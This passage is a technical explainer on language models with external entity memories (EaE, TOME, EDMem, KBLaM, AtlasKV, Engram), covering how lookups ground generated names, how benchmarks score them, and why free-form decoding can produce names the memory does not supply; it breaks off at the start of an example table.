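# External entity memories in language models: how they ground answers and why free-form generation can bypass them

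## Entities, names and what it means for an answer to be grounded

An external entity memory is a table that a language model uses as it processes and generates text. Each row holds a learned vector representing one entity, meaning a particular person, place, organisation, work or event. In *A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) built EDMem, a model of this kind with a table of one million entities. They wanted it to generate text using knowledge about entities without having to fetch and read documents for every question.

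The table supplies information, but the model still generates each name piece by piece. Unless something restricts its output, the model can write a name that is not in the table, or one unrelated to the rows it consulted.

### Spelling a name from tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings such as common words, parts of words and punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. "Utah" might take one token and "Mulgrew" two or three. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

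A name therefore has no probability of its own. If it consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T and follows the text x, its probability is a product:

P(name | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose a model answering a question about an actor gives "Kate" a probability of 0.6 and then "Mulgrew" a probability of 0.5. The full name has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The remaining 0.7 covers every other continuation, including other people called Kate and strings that don't name anyone. Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in the training text, and it treats the tokens of a name like any others.

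A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding is a vector that represents an item, and training tends to give similar vectors to items used in similar ways. The token "Paris" has the same embedding whether it refers to the French capital, the town in Texas or the Trojan prince, while an entity embedding represents only one of them. In EDMem, an entity embedding condenses the contexts in which Wikipedia mentions that entity. A knowledge base stores facts in a form that is easier to read, often as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France).

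An entity also differs from its name. A mention is the words in a text that refer to an entity, and an alias table lists the strings that can refer to each entity. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 aliases per answer entity in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. One name can also refer to several entities. A test question in Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), *SimpleQA Verified*, asks for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. It includes his nationality, profession and birth year because "Juan Guzmán" alone could mean many people. Choosing the stored entity that a mention refers to is called entity linking. A model can link a mention to the right entity and still misspell the name, or choose the wrong person and spell that person's name correctly.

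### Closed book and open book

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights without consulting an external store. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested it in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* by giving models only a question. They called this task closed-book question answering, after exams in which students must rely on memory. In the open-book version, the model can search an outside source, usually a collection of documents, and read what it finds.

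Giving a model a passage that contains the answer helps even when the model was trained on that passage. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models whose training data is open to inspection. Larger versions answered more questions closed-book, but every version improved sharply when given a passage from its training data that contained the answer. Training on a fact evidently does not guarantee that a model can recall it.

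An entity memory fits this scheme awkwardly. Zhang and colleagues class EDMem as closed-book because it retrieves no documents, but it does look up entries in its entity memory. A model described as "closed-book" in the research literature therefore may not answer from its general weights alone.

### Four questions about an answer

When a model with an entity memory answers with a name, there are four separate things to find out.

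1. Is the name valid? It is if the string is the name or a listed alias of some entry in the memory. A string comparison settles this.
2. Did the model read that entry? A record of the lookup can show which entries the model used and how much weight each received.
3. Did the entry determine the output? It did if the model would have written something else had the entry been different or absent. Finding out takes an experiment.
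4. Is the answer true? That depends on the world, or on whatever reference stands in for it.

An answer is grounded in the memory when the model reads an entry and that entry determines the output. The output bypasses the memory when the model writes a name that was not determined by the entries it read.

An invented example shows how these can differ. The composer Ada Lorne comes from the town of Marrick. The memory has entries for Marrick and another town, Dunholt. Someone asks which town Lorne comes from.

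| What the model does | Valid name? | Read that town's entry? | Entry determined output? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the Marrick entry and writes "Marrick"; without the entry it would have written "Dunholt" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the Marrick entry and writes "Marrick"; without the entry it would have written "Marrick" anyway | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads only the Dunholt entry and writes "Marrick" from its weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
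| Reads the Dunholt entry by mistake and writes "Dunholt" because of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads only the Marrick entry and writes "Dunholt" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reads the Marrick entry and, because of it, writes "Marrick-on-Sea", the town's full name, which the alias table lacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the six rows end in the same correct word, so a grader who sees only that word cannot tell them apart. The mistaken lookup of Dunholt is troubling because the answer is wrong even though the memory worked exactly as designed.

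Something close to the "Dunholt" bypass happened in EDMem. Zhang and colleagues had the model explain why it is false that the Chicago Symphony Orchestra started in Indiana. With no restriction on its output, the model wrote that the orchestra started in Utah. The five memory entries with the most weight at that point were Illinois, Chicago, Cook County, Wisconsin and the United States. Utah is a real place but a false answer, and the model seems not to have read its entry. However, EDMem reads entries to varying degrees, blending the hundred with the highest weights at each lookup. Zhang and colleagues list only the top five, so the Utah entry may have contributed a little.

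### Two senses of hallucination

People often call an error like "Utah" a hallucination, but the word has two common senses. It can mean a fluent statement that is false, which is how Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where they describe "plausible yet incorrect statements". It can also mean a statement that isn't supported by the source the model was meant to use, whether or not the statement is true.

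The second sense is older. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where "hallucination" meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarisation. Summarisation researchers came to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes. As models began to answer questions without a source, the word gradually came to mean a false statement. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone working on summarisation would call that reply a hallucination, but someone working on factual questions would not.

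Their remedy is to require evaluators to specify the reference (what counts as true), which parts of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A model then hallucinates if at least one claim in its output is false according to that reference. This definition is narrower than the one used in summarisation, because a claim that the reference doesn't settle counts as unknown, not as a hallucination.

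*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or the training data, whether or not the output is true. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition. If a document says that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

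With an entity memory, an answer can be supported but false, as when a model repeats an outdated entry, or true but unsupported, as when it ignores the entry and recalls the current fact. Falsehood and lack of support therefore need separate checks and different repairs. *HalluWorld* (2026) makes the general point that misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting misinformation need different forms of mitigation, even though all three are called hallucination. Making a model follow its memory more closely would stop it from ignoring entries but would not correct a wrong one.

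### What the usual measures can show

Most scores in this field rest on exact match, which counts an answer as right if it is identical to an accepted answer once minor formatting differences are removed. Roberts and colleagues put both strings in lower case and removed articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The method is easy to apply, but it marks a correct alias wrong if the alias isn't among the accepted answers. When they checked 150 answers that had been marked wrong, 40 were right. One was "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", where the accepted answer was "kate mulgrew". An answer must therefore be both correct and written in an accepted form, which favours systems that output names exactly as a list spells them.

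The rule also varies between papers. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accepts any listed alias within the first 100 characters of the output for two of its question sets, and still calls this exact match. Scores under the two rules are not comparable.

Three older question sets recur in work on entity memories. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts and accepts Wikipedia aliases as answers. Natural Questions consists of search engine queries, each paired with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. WebQuestions also starts from web queries, but matches them to entries in a knowledge base called Freebase. All three suit an entity memory because most of their answers are entities (84% in TriviaQA, 70% in Natural Questions and 89% in WebQuestions, by Zhang and colleagues' count). A good score shows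 that a system can name the right entity, but not where it got the name. Haas and colleagues regard TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high for the results to tell the models apart.

PopQA targets obscure entities, where recall is weakest. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the dataset's 14,000 questions from knowledge-base triples and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. Because every question comes from a stored triple, a researcher can check whether a memory covers the subject. A model can still guess some answers, because a surname can suggest a nationality and saying "red" can work fairly well for questions about colour.

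T-REx, which aligns 11 million triples with sentences from encyclopedia abstracts (*T-REx*, 2018), has the same weakness. Its use as a test follows *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which turned stored facts into statements with a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) notes that many of the triples are easy to guess, for instance that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian. The format lets researchers control precisely which fact they test, but a correct completion is weak evidence that the model looked the fact up.

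The answers in SimpleQA Verified are harder to guess. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced its parent, SimpleQA, which had 4,326 short questions. Haas and colleagues removed duplicates and faulty answers and kept 1,000 questions. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

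F1 can hide how often a model answers wrongly. In the 2025 results, GPT-4.1 attempted nearly everything, got 39.8% of the questions right and about 60% wrong, and scored 39.9. Claude Opus 4 declined most questions, got 19.2% right and only about 16% wrong, and scored 28.3. Someone worried mainly about false names might well prefer Claude Opus 4 despite its lower score. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for persistent hallucination, since grading that penalises uncertainty teaches models to guess.

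Haas and colleagues designed the set to measure what models recall from their weights, and they report near-perfect results when models are allowed to use tools such as search. For a model with an external memory, the score mostly measures what the memory covers and how well the lookup works.

FActScore deals with longer text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had models write biographies, split each one into short single-fact statements, and computed the share that Wikipedia supports. For a biography y with the set of statements A, checked against a source C:

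f(y) = (number of statements in A that C supports) ÷ (number of statements in A)

The final score averages f over the biographies the model wrote, excluding refusals. It measures only precision, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a full one. A statement counts as supported if Wikipedia supports it, whether the model recalled it from its weights or took it from an external memory.

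None of these scores shows whether an entry determined the output. Testing that requires changing the store and running the test again. Feldman and colleagues ran such a test on Co-LMLM, a small model trained to fetch facts from a text store instead of memorising them. They compared the 360-million-parameter version with and without lookup. Without it, the share of correct answers on SimpleQA Verified fell from 21.2% to 0.7%, so nearly all of that performance depended on the store. On T-REx it fell from 47.4% to 27.4%, so the model could still recall or guess many completions without the store.

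The T-REx result also shows that comparing two models' scores can be misleading about how much one of them relies on its store. Co-LMLM scored 47.4% with its store and 20 points less without it, yet an ordinary model of the same size with no store scored 46.3%. Even removing the store only shows its effect on the overall score. To establish that a particular entry determined a particular name, a researcher would have to alter that entry and see whether the name changes.

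## How an entity memory is built and read

EDMem reads its table in much the same way as an earlier Google model, Entities as Experts (EaE) (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020). EaE is a language model with a table of one million entity vectors, which were trained along with the rest of the model. It reads a whole passage in which some words are hidden and fills in the gaps, rather than writing text from left to right as a chatbot does. This makes it simpler than a text generator, so the steps of a lookup are easier to follow.

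EaE is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, so the hidden state for "Darwin" reflects the words around it. Without a memory, a transformer must build its representation of Charles Darwin from the ambiguous words "Charles" and "Darwin". EaE can instead fetch a vector specific to Darwin from its memory, even when a text calls him "the father of natural selection".

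### From a mention to a query

EaE has twelve layers and looks up entities between the fourth and fifth, when each hidden state already contains some context. A small classifier labels every token as the beginning of a mention, inside a mention, or outside any mention. In "Charles Darwin sailed", the correct labels are beginning, inside and outside. The model looks up only these detected mentions in the table.

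For each mention, the model takes the hidden states of the first and last tokens, x_s and x_t. It joins them end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, W_f:

h = W_f [x_s ; x_t]

The query is the vector h, which has 256 numbers, as many as each row of the table. Training pushes h towards the row for the mentioned entity, so this step is a form of entity linking inside the model.

### Reading a blend of rows

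The model compares h with each row by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A higher dot product means a closer match. The model keeps the 100 rows with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, using a function called softmax. The weight of row e_j is:

α_j = exp(e_j · h) ÷ Σ exp(e_k · h), summing over the 100 rows kept

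The model then adds up the rows in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the hidden state of the mention's first token:

E = Σ α_j e_j

new x_s = LayerNorm(x_s + W_b E)

Here W_b is a learned matrix that converts E to the length of a hidden state, and LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard range. The other eight layers then process the passage as usual. Only the first token of the mention receives the memory vector directly, and the other tokens get information from it through attention.

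Suppose the mention is "Darwin", and that vectors have two numbers instead of 256. The query is (1, 0). The table has rows for Charles Darwin (2, 1), the city of Darwin (1, 3) and the Charles River (0, 2), so the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The blend is then:

0.67 × (2, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 3) + 0.09 × (0, 2) ≈ (1.6, 1.6)

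This vector matches no row in the table because it mixes Charles Darwin's row with small amounts of the city's and the river's. Even a lookup that put all its weight on Charles Darwin would return only the numbers (2, 1), because the rows don't store spellings. The layers above have to produce any name in the output.

The model could avoid blending by reading only the best match. When Févry and colleagues restricted the lookup to one row, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 43.2% to 40.1%. With ten rows it was 43.1%, so nearly all the benefit comes from a few entities. A single row may do worse because it always gets a weight of 1, however poor the match, so the weight gives the layers above no information about how reliable the lookup is.

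### Training the lookup

Févry and colleagues trained the model on English Wikipedia, cut into 32 million short passages. The hyperlinks served as labels for entity linking, since a link on the word "Darwin" points to one particular article. They hid 20% of the mentions and trained the model to minimise the sum of three cross-entropy losses. Each loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

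- **Mention detection:** −log P(correct label), for the beginning, inside or outside label of every token.
- **Entity linking:** −log [exp(e* · h) ÷ Σ exp(e_k · h)], for every hyperlinked mention, where e* is the row of the linked entity and the sum runs over all one million rows.
- **Masked language modelling:** −log P(hidden token | visible text), for every hidden token separately.

The linking loss applies to the lookup and to a second query that the model forms after its last layer. It covers only the 12% of mentions that have hyperlinks. For the rest, the model learns what to look up only from whether the lookup helps it predict masked text.

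The rows start as random numbers and get their content from training. In a smaller experiment with 200,000 entities, Févry and colleagues also tried starting from vectors derived from a knowledge base. TriviaQA accuracy was 24.2% with those vectors frozen and 30.6% when they were adjusted during training. Random vectors of the same length reached 30.9%, so training the rows mattered much more than their initial values.

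### How much the table contributes

To find out how the memory affected the model, Févry and colleagues trained versions with parts removed. They measured how many hidden tokens each version predicted correctly and how many T-REx statements it completed correctly.

| Version | Parameters | Hidden tokens correct | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| EaE | 367 million | 56.9% | 37.4% |
| Memory layer without the linking loss | 366 million | 46.9% | 30.0% |
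| No memory layer | 366 million | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| Deeper model (24 layers) with no entity table | 340 million | 53.4% | 31.4% |

The version with no memory layer still has the entity table and the linking loss, but it uses them only after the last layer, to identify entities, so its token predictions can't use the table's rows. EaE's advantage of about 12 points therefore comes from reading the table partway through the model's layers, not from extra parameters or labels.

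Supervision was just as important. The linking loss used hyperlinks to teach the model which of its million memory slots belonged to which entity. Without that loss, the memory layer added only two points of token accuracy, and the model did slightly worse on T-REx than it did with no memory at all.

EaE also beat the 24-layer model on token accuracy, but did slightly worse on perplexity, which rises as a model assigns less probability to the correct tokens. Févry and colleagues think EaE is overconfident when it is wrong. An overconfident model may state a false name as confidently as a true one.

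Two of EaE's mistakes suggest that its answers followed the memory entries it looked up. Asked which early aviator flew a plane christened Jason, EaE linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek mythology and answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson. Asked which manufacturer makes the "Jimmy", a misspelling of the Suzuki Jimny, it linked the word to Marcos Engineering, a different car maker, and answered "Brixham", an English town. When the researchers corrected the spelling, EaE found the right entity and answered correctly. The correction changed the text as well as the lookup, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the entry.

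### Why EaE can only answer with a stored entity

EaE answers questions in a way that rules out invented names. Févry and colleagues add a special token to the end of the question. After the last layer, the model forms a query from that token, compares it with every row of the table, and returns the entity with the highest score:

answer = the entity j for which e_j · h is largest

The output is a row number that corresponds to a name in a list. The answer is always a valid name, but it may be wrong, as "Icarus" was.

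The restriction also means EaE can't correctly answer a question whose answer has no row in the table. One question asked for the year in which Hirohito died, the Exxon Valdez ran aground and San Francisco had its worst earthquake since 1906. The answer is 1989, but the table had no row for that year, and EaE chose "1990s". Févry and colleagues couldn't match 15% of TriviaQA answers and 9% of WebQuestions answers to an entity in the table, so EaE could score at most 85% on TriviaQA and 91% on WebQuestions.

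Even so, EaE did well for its time, scoring 43.2% on TriviaQA, slightly above T5-11B's 42.3%. T5-11B has about 30 times as many parameters and belongs to the family of text generators that Roberts and colleagues tested. It reached 53.3% after extra training on filling in names and dates, so the entity table was not the only way to improve recall.

EaE still did much worse on answers it had seen fewer than 100 times in training, probably because their rows held too little information. It also couldn't handle an entity outside the original million, since a new row would need training like the others.

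### One vector for each mention

Everything Wikipedia says about an entity has to fit into a single row of 256 numbers. *Mention Memory* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2021) instead stores a separate entry for each mention of an entity. The memory in its model, TOME, has about 150 million entries, one for every linked mention in English Wikipedia. One entry for Barack Obama might reflect a sentence about his election, and another a sentence about his birthplace.

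A separate encoder reads Wikipedia and produces two vectors for each mention. The key helps the model find the entry, and the value carries the information it receives. (In EaE, one vector does both jobs.) TOME forms its query q much as EaE does, finds the K entries whose keys match best, and blends their values:

α_i = exp(q · key_i) ÷ Σ exp(q · key_k), summing over the K entries kept

V = Σ α_i value_i

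TOME then adds V to the hidden state, as EaE does with E. One version, TOME-2, does the lookup and addition twice, so the second query can use what the first lookup found. In one test, the model had to check a claim that a song by the singer Fergie came just before "Life Goes On". The entry with the most weight in the first lookup described a different song called "Life Goes On". The entry with the most weight in the second lookup described Fergie's song and its place among the album's singles.

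The finer detail helped a great deal. TOME-2 scored 54.6% on TriviaQA, against EaE's 43.2%, and 66.0% on EntityQuestions, which asks about rarer entities, against EaE's 32.5%. But it needs far more storage. With 128 numbers per key and 512 per value, its memory holds about 96 billion numbers, while EaE's table holds 256 million. The 220 million parameters that de Jong and colleagues report for TOME exclude the memory, so TOME looks smaller than EaE by that count.

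TOME can also use entries that it never saw in training. De Jong and colleagues removed every mention of the answers to a set of questions from the memory, trained the model on what was left, and then restored the missing entries for the test. The model answered 17.6% of the TriviaQA questions in this set correctly, about the same as a model that had the full memory throughout (17.4%). Both scores are low because the answers tended to be rare entities. The test shows that running the encoder on new text can add an entity without retraining the model.

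To answer a question, TOME adds up the weights of each entity's retrieved mentions and picks the entity with the highest total. Like EaE, it can only return an entity it has stored.

### One key and value for each fact

EaE and TOME both need a model trained from the start to use a memory. KBLaM (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to an existing chatbot. Each entry represents a fact instead of an entity or mention. A fact is a triple of name, property and value, such as the name of a fictional software tool, the property "purpose", and a phrase describing that purpose.

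For each fact, a ready-made sentence encoder turns the phrase "The [property] of [name]" into one vector and the property's value into another. Learned matrices called adapters then convert the two vectors into an attention key and an attention value for every layer of the language model. The pair takes up as much room in attention as a single token, however long the original text was.

In ordinary attention, each token's query meets the keys of that token and the ones before it, and the model blends their values by softmax. KBLaM adds the stored facts to the same blend. If there are M facts, with keys K_m and values V_m, the output at token n is:

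y_n = [Σ exp(a_m) V_m + Σ exp(b_i) v_i] ÷ [Σ exp(a_m) + Σ exp(b_i)]

The sums with m run over the M facts, and the sums with i run over the tokens up to n. The score a_m compares the token with fact m, and b_i compares it with token i. Both are dot products divided by √D, where D is the length of the vectors:

a_m = q̃_n · K_m ÷ √D

b_i = q_n · k_i ÷ √D

The query q̃_n comes from an extra learned matrix that KBLaM uses only for facts. If M is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary attention.

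Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention, after the shape of the table of scores. Each token in the prompt can attend to the facts and to earlier tokens, but the facts don't attend to one another. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to M, the number of facts. If the same facts were text in the prompt, it would grow with the square of their total length. Wang and colleagues fitted more than 10,000 facts into an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Because the facts are independent, changing one means recomputing only its key and value.

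If a store holds 10,000 irrelevant facts and each receives a little weight, together they can outweigh the few dozen tokens of the prompt. Wang and colleagues correct for this by adding log C − log M to every fact's score, where M is the number of facts in the store and C is 100, the largest number of facts the model saw at once in training. This multiplies each fact's contribution by C/M, which is 1/100 for a store of 10,000. The relevant fact is scaled down too, so its score must be about 4.6 higher (the natural logarithm of 100) to have the same influence as it would in a store of 100.

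Training KBLaM changes only the adapters and the extra query matrices, not the original model. The training data used invented facts, so that the model would learn to read entries instead of memorising them, and included questions that no stored fact could answer, to teach it to refuse. Unlike EaE and TOME, KBLaM writes its answers token by token. Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed-length vector may not preserve the exact wording of a fact, which is a problem for names and numbers. On a store built from the emails of the energy company Enron, which was quite unlike the training data, KBLaM's answers kept the general meaning but differed more in wording and detail.

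### Scaling up to a billion facts

*AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) extends KBLaM's approach to much larger stores. It keeps rectangular attention but changes the training data and the search. KBLaM's training facts had only three properties (description, objectives and purpose), while AtlasKV's come from a large knowledge graph with many kinds of relation.

AtlasKV avoids comparing each query with every key by grouping similar keys into clusters and those clusters into larger ones, which gives three levels. In the main setting, the model keeps the best 128 top-level clusters, then the best 64 of the clusters inside them, and finally the best 16 individual facts. With a billion facts, the model would compare each query with about 1,000 keys at the top level, 128,000 at the middle level and 64,000 at the bottom, or about 193,000 in total. Huang and colleagues report that a billion-fact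 store needs less than 20 gigabytes of GPU memory, because most of the keys and values can stay in the computer's ordinary memory.

Whether the model finds the right fact is a different matter. Huang and colleagues measured how often the relevant fact received the highest attention weight, using stores of up to 10,000 facts. The results at 10,000, after equal amounts of training, were:

| Source of the facts | KBLaM | AtlasKV with clusters | AtlasKV comparing every key |
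|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 9.1% | 21.8% | 27.3% |
| Academic papers | 0.0% | 16.4% | 47.3% |
| Web pages | 3.6% | 40.0% | 61.8% |

KBLaM may be at a disadvantage because this test used a smaller sentence encoder than the one Wang and colleagues chose, and they had found that the choice of encoder affects performance. But AtlasKV also missed the right fact more than half the time when it searched by clusters. Its accuracy at a billion facts is unknown and could be much lower. A store of 10,000 facts has only about 22 top-level clusters, so a model that keeps 128 discards none of them, but at a billion facts it would discard most of them before searching further.

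### Memories whose slots have no label

In all these systems, a person can see what an entry stands for. Another line of research gives the model a large table whose contents are learned during training. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made such tables practical by building each key from two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, a model can address a million slots while storing only 2,000 half-keys. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) used several million slots and read them with essentially the same equations as TOME, finding the best keys, applying softmax and blending the values. But the keys and values are all trained parameters and the slots have no names, so knowing which slot the model read doesn't reveal which entity, if any, the slot concerns.

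The Chinese company DeepSeek has since put an unlabelled memory into a large released model. Its design, Engram, comes from Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram doesn't search for matching keys. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters, and feeds each sequence into eight hash functions. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any input into a number, in this case a row number. The model fetches the rows and joins them into one vector, e. It then decides how much of e to use by comparing it with the current hidden state x:

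g = sigmoid[norm(x) · norm(W_K e) ÷ √d]

output = g × W_V e

A sigmoid keeps the gate, g, between 0 and 1. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens widest at the end of familiar phrases and names such as "Alexander the Great".

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 5.7 billion were in Engram tables. When they switched the tables off, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Some of the drop may occur because the model was not trained to run without the tables. As with Co-LMLM on T-REx, the drop also overstates the benefit of adding them. A model of the same size without tables scored 48.8% on TriviaQA and 19.2% on PopQA, compared with 50.7% and 19.4% for the model with them. The tables seem to store knowledge that would otherwise have been stored elsewhere in the model's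 weights.

The released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network, according to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that setting the tables to zero cut the model's PopQA accuracy from 52.4% to about 16%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. In one example, the model correctly answered "Anthony Burgess" when asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, but answered "Ellen Gilchrist" after Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number and left the rest of the model alone. The content of the tables therefore determined which name the model gave, but the compression altered every row at once, so it can't show which rows mattered. The gate was widest on the tokens of "Pianoplayers".

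Engram's rows are harder to interpret than entity vectors because they correspond to short strings of tokens. Different strings can share a row. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that storing many phrases in fewer slots makes the stored values less precise, and that a value shaped by one phrase can cause errors when the model processes another. Using eight hash functions helps because two phrases that share a row in one table rarely share one in all the others. The gate can also suppress a value that doesn't fit the context.

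A single fact can also depend on many rows, since different wordings trigger different lookups. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this in *EngramEdit* when they tried to change facts by altering only the memory. After they fine-tuned the rows used at the subject's name, the model gave the new answer to 99.0% of the edited prompts but only 59.1% of paraphrases. Their own method generates several wordings of each fact, works out what the memory must supply for the model to give the new answer, and solves for one set of row changes that works for all the wordings. It makes smaller changes to rows that many other phrases use. This raised success on paraphrases to 97.0%, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. In KBLaM, the same correction would mean replacing one key and value.

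A model can also learn not to use a memory. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on two smaller models named Logos and Praxis, describes an Engram-style memory that ended up almost unused.

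## Why free-form generation can produce names the memory does not supply

EaE and TOME answer by picking a stored entity, so they can't produce a name outside their memory, but they also can't write sentences. EDMem keeps a table of entities and adds a decoder that writes text. In its simplest mode, which Zhang and colleagues call free-form generation, nothing forces the names in that text to match the table.

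### Reading the memory before writing the name

EDMem is an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder reads the whole input, such as a question. The decoder then generates the output from left to right, using attention to draw on the encoder's hidden states. The encoder and decoder each have twelve layers, and each accesses the table of one million entities after its fourth layer.

Two special tokens mark where a mention starts and ends. In "The orchestra started in Illinois", they come just before and just after "Illinois". A separate entity-linking program places the markers in the question, but the decoder has to generate them in the answer, where each marker has a probability like any other token.

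EDMem looks up the memory at every start marker, using the marker's hidden state after the fourth layer, h, to form the query. As in EaE, the lookup returns a weighted blend of rows. EDMem converts this blend to the length of a hidden state, which gives a vector m, and adds it:

new h = LayerNorm(h + m)

EaE and EDMem differ mainly in how they form the memory query. EaE uses the first and last tokens of a mention that is already in the text. When EDMem's decoder reaches a start marker, it has not yet generated the name, so it must form the query from the question and the words so far. The decoder also reads the memory only once per name, at the start marker, so the name's later tokens get information from the lookup only through attention to that marker.

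After the last layer, two output heads use the decoder's hidden states. A head is a final calculation that turns a hidden state into a prediction. The token head scores every token in the vocabulary, while the entity head scores every row of the table, much as EaE does when it answers a question. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

L = L_token + λ L_entity

L_token is the negative log probability of the correct text. L_entity is the negative log of the weight on the correct entity, summed over all the lookups and the entity head's predictions. The constant λ balances the two losses. During training on Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues also hid half of all mentions completely, to encourage the model to use its memory when it fills in names.

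Both losses reward correct predictions, but neither directly penalises disagreement between the two heads. The entity head can predict Illinois while the token head predicts "Utah". In free-form mode, only the token head generates the text, so the entity head's prediction has no effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the string between two markers "may not be a valid entity name".

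### Why every string remains possible

The token head gives each token v a score, z_v, which is the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for that token. Softmax makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z_v), which is always greater than zero. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, so it is also greater than zero. The memory can change the scores by changing the hidden state, but no finite change in the scores can reduce a name's probability to zero.

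Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the memory only has to make the correct token rank first, but it may fail to do so. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies cases in which a language model writes the wrong token even though its hidden state contains recoverable evidence for the correct one. It defines a selection margin as the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other content token. If the margin is negative, the model writes the wrong token.

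The paper also splits the final hidden state into its average over many prompts and the deviation for the prompt at hand. The average gives each token a baseline score, and the deviation adds the evidence from this particular prompt. Here is how that could produce the wrong state, with invented numbers:

| Token | Baseline | From this prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
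| Utah | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The evidence from the prompt strongly favours "Illinois", but "Utah" starts with a large enough lead to keep the higher score. The margin is −0.5, which makes "Utah" about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as probable as "Illinois". Nobody has measured these quantities in EDMem, but the example shows how a lookup could find the right entity and shift the scores towards it without changing the answer.

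Names with several tokens can also go wrong by combining parts of different entries. Suppose the memory holds two people, Ann Lee and Anna Leigh. At the start of the name, the model gives "Ann" a probability of 0.6 and "Anna" 0.4. After "Ann", it gives "Lee" 0.45 and "Leigh" 0.55. Greedy decoding picks "Ann" and then "Leigh", which produces a name that isn't in the memory.

A more thorough search wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose that after "Anna" the model gives "Leigh" 0.7 and "Lee" 0.3. The four possible names then have these probabilities:

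| Name | Probability | In the memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Leigh | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | No |
| Anna Leigh | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Yes |
| Ann Lee | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | Yes |
| Anna Lee | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | No |

The two valid names have a total probability of 0.55, which is more than the two invalid names have. But the most probable single name is invalid, so a search through all four for the most probable one would return an invalid name. Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities would produce an invalid name 45% of the time.

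A blended lookup could easily produce probabilities like these. If the rows for Ann Lee and Anna Leigh get similar weights, the model adds a single mixed vector to the hidden state, and the decoding rule does not require "Lee" to follow "Ann". The token head may also have learned from ordinary text that "Leigh" often follows "Ann".

### Four ways around the memory

Zhang and colleagues print several free-form answers along with the five entries that had the most weight when the model wrote a particular name.

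| Prompt | Free-form answer | Name examined | Five highest-weighted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
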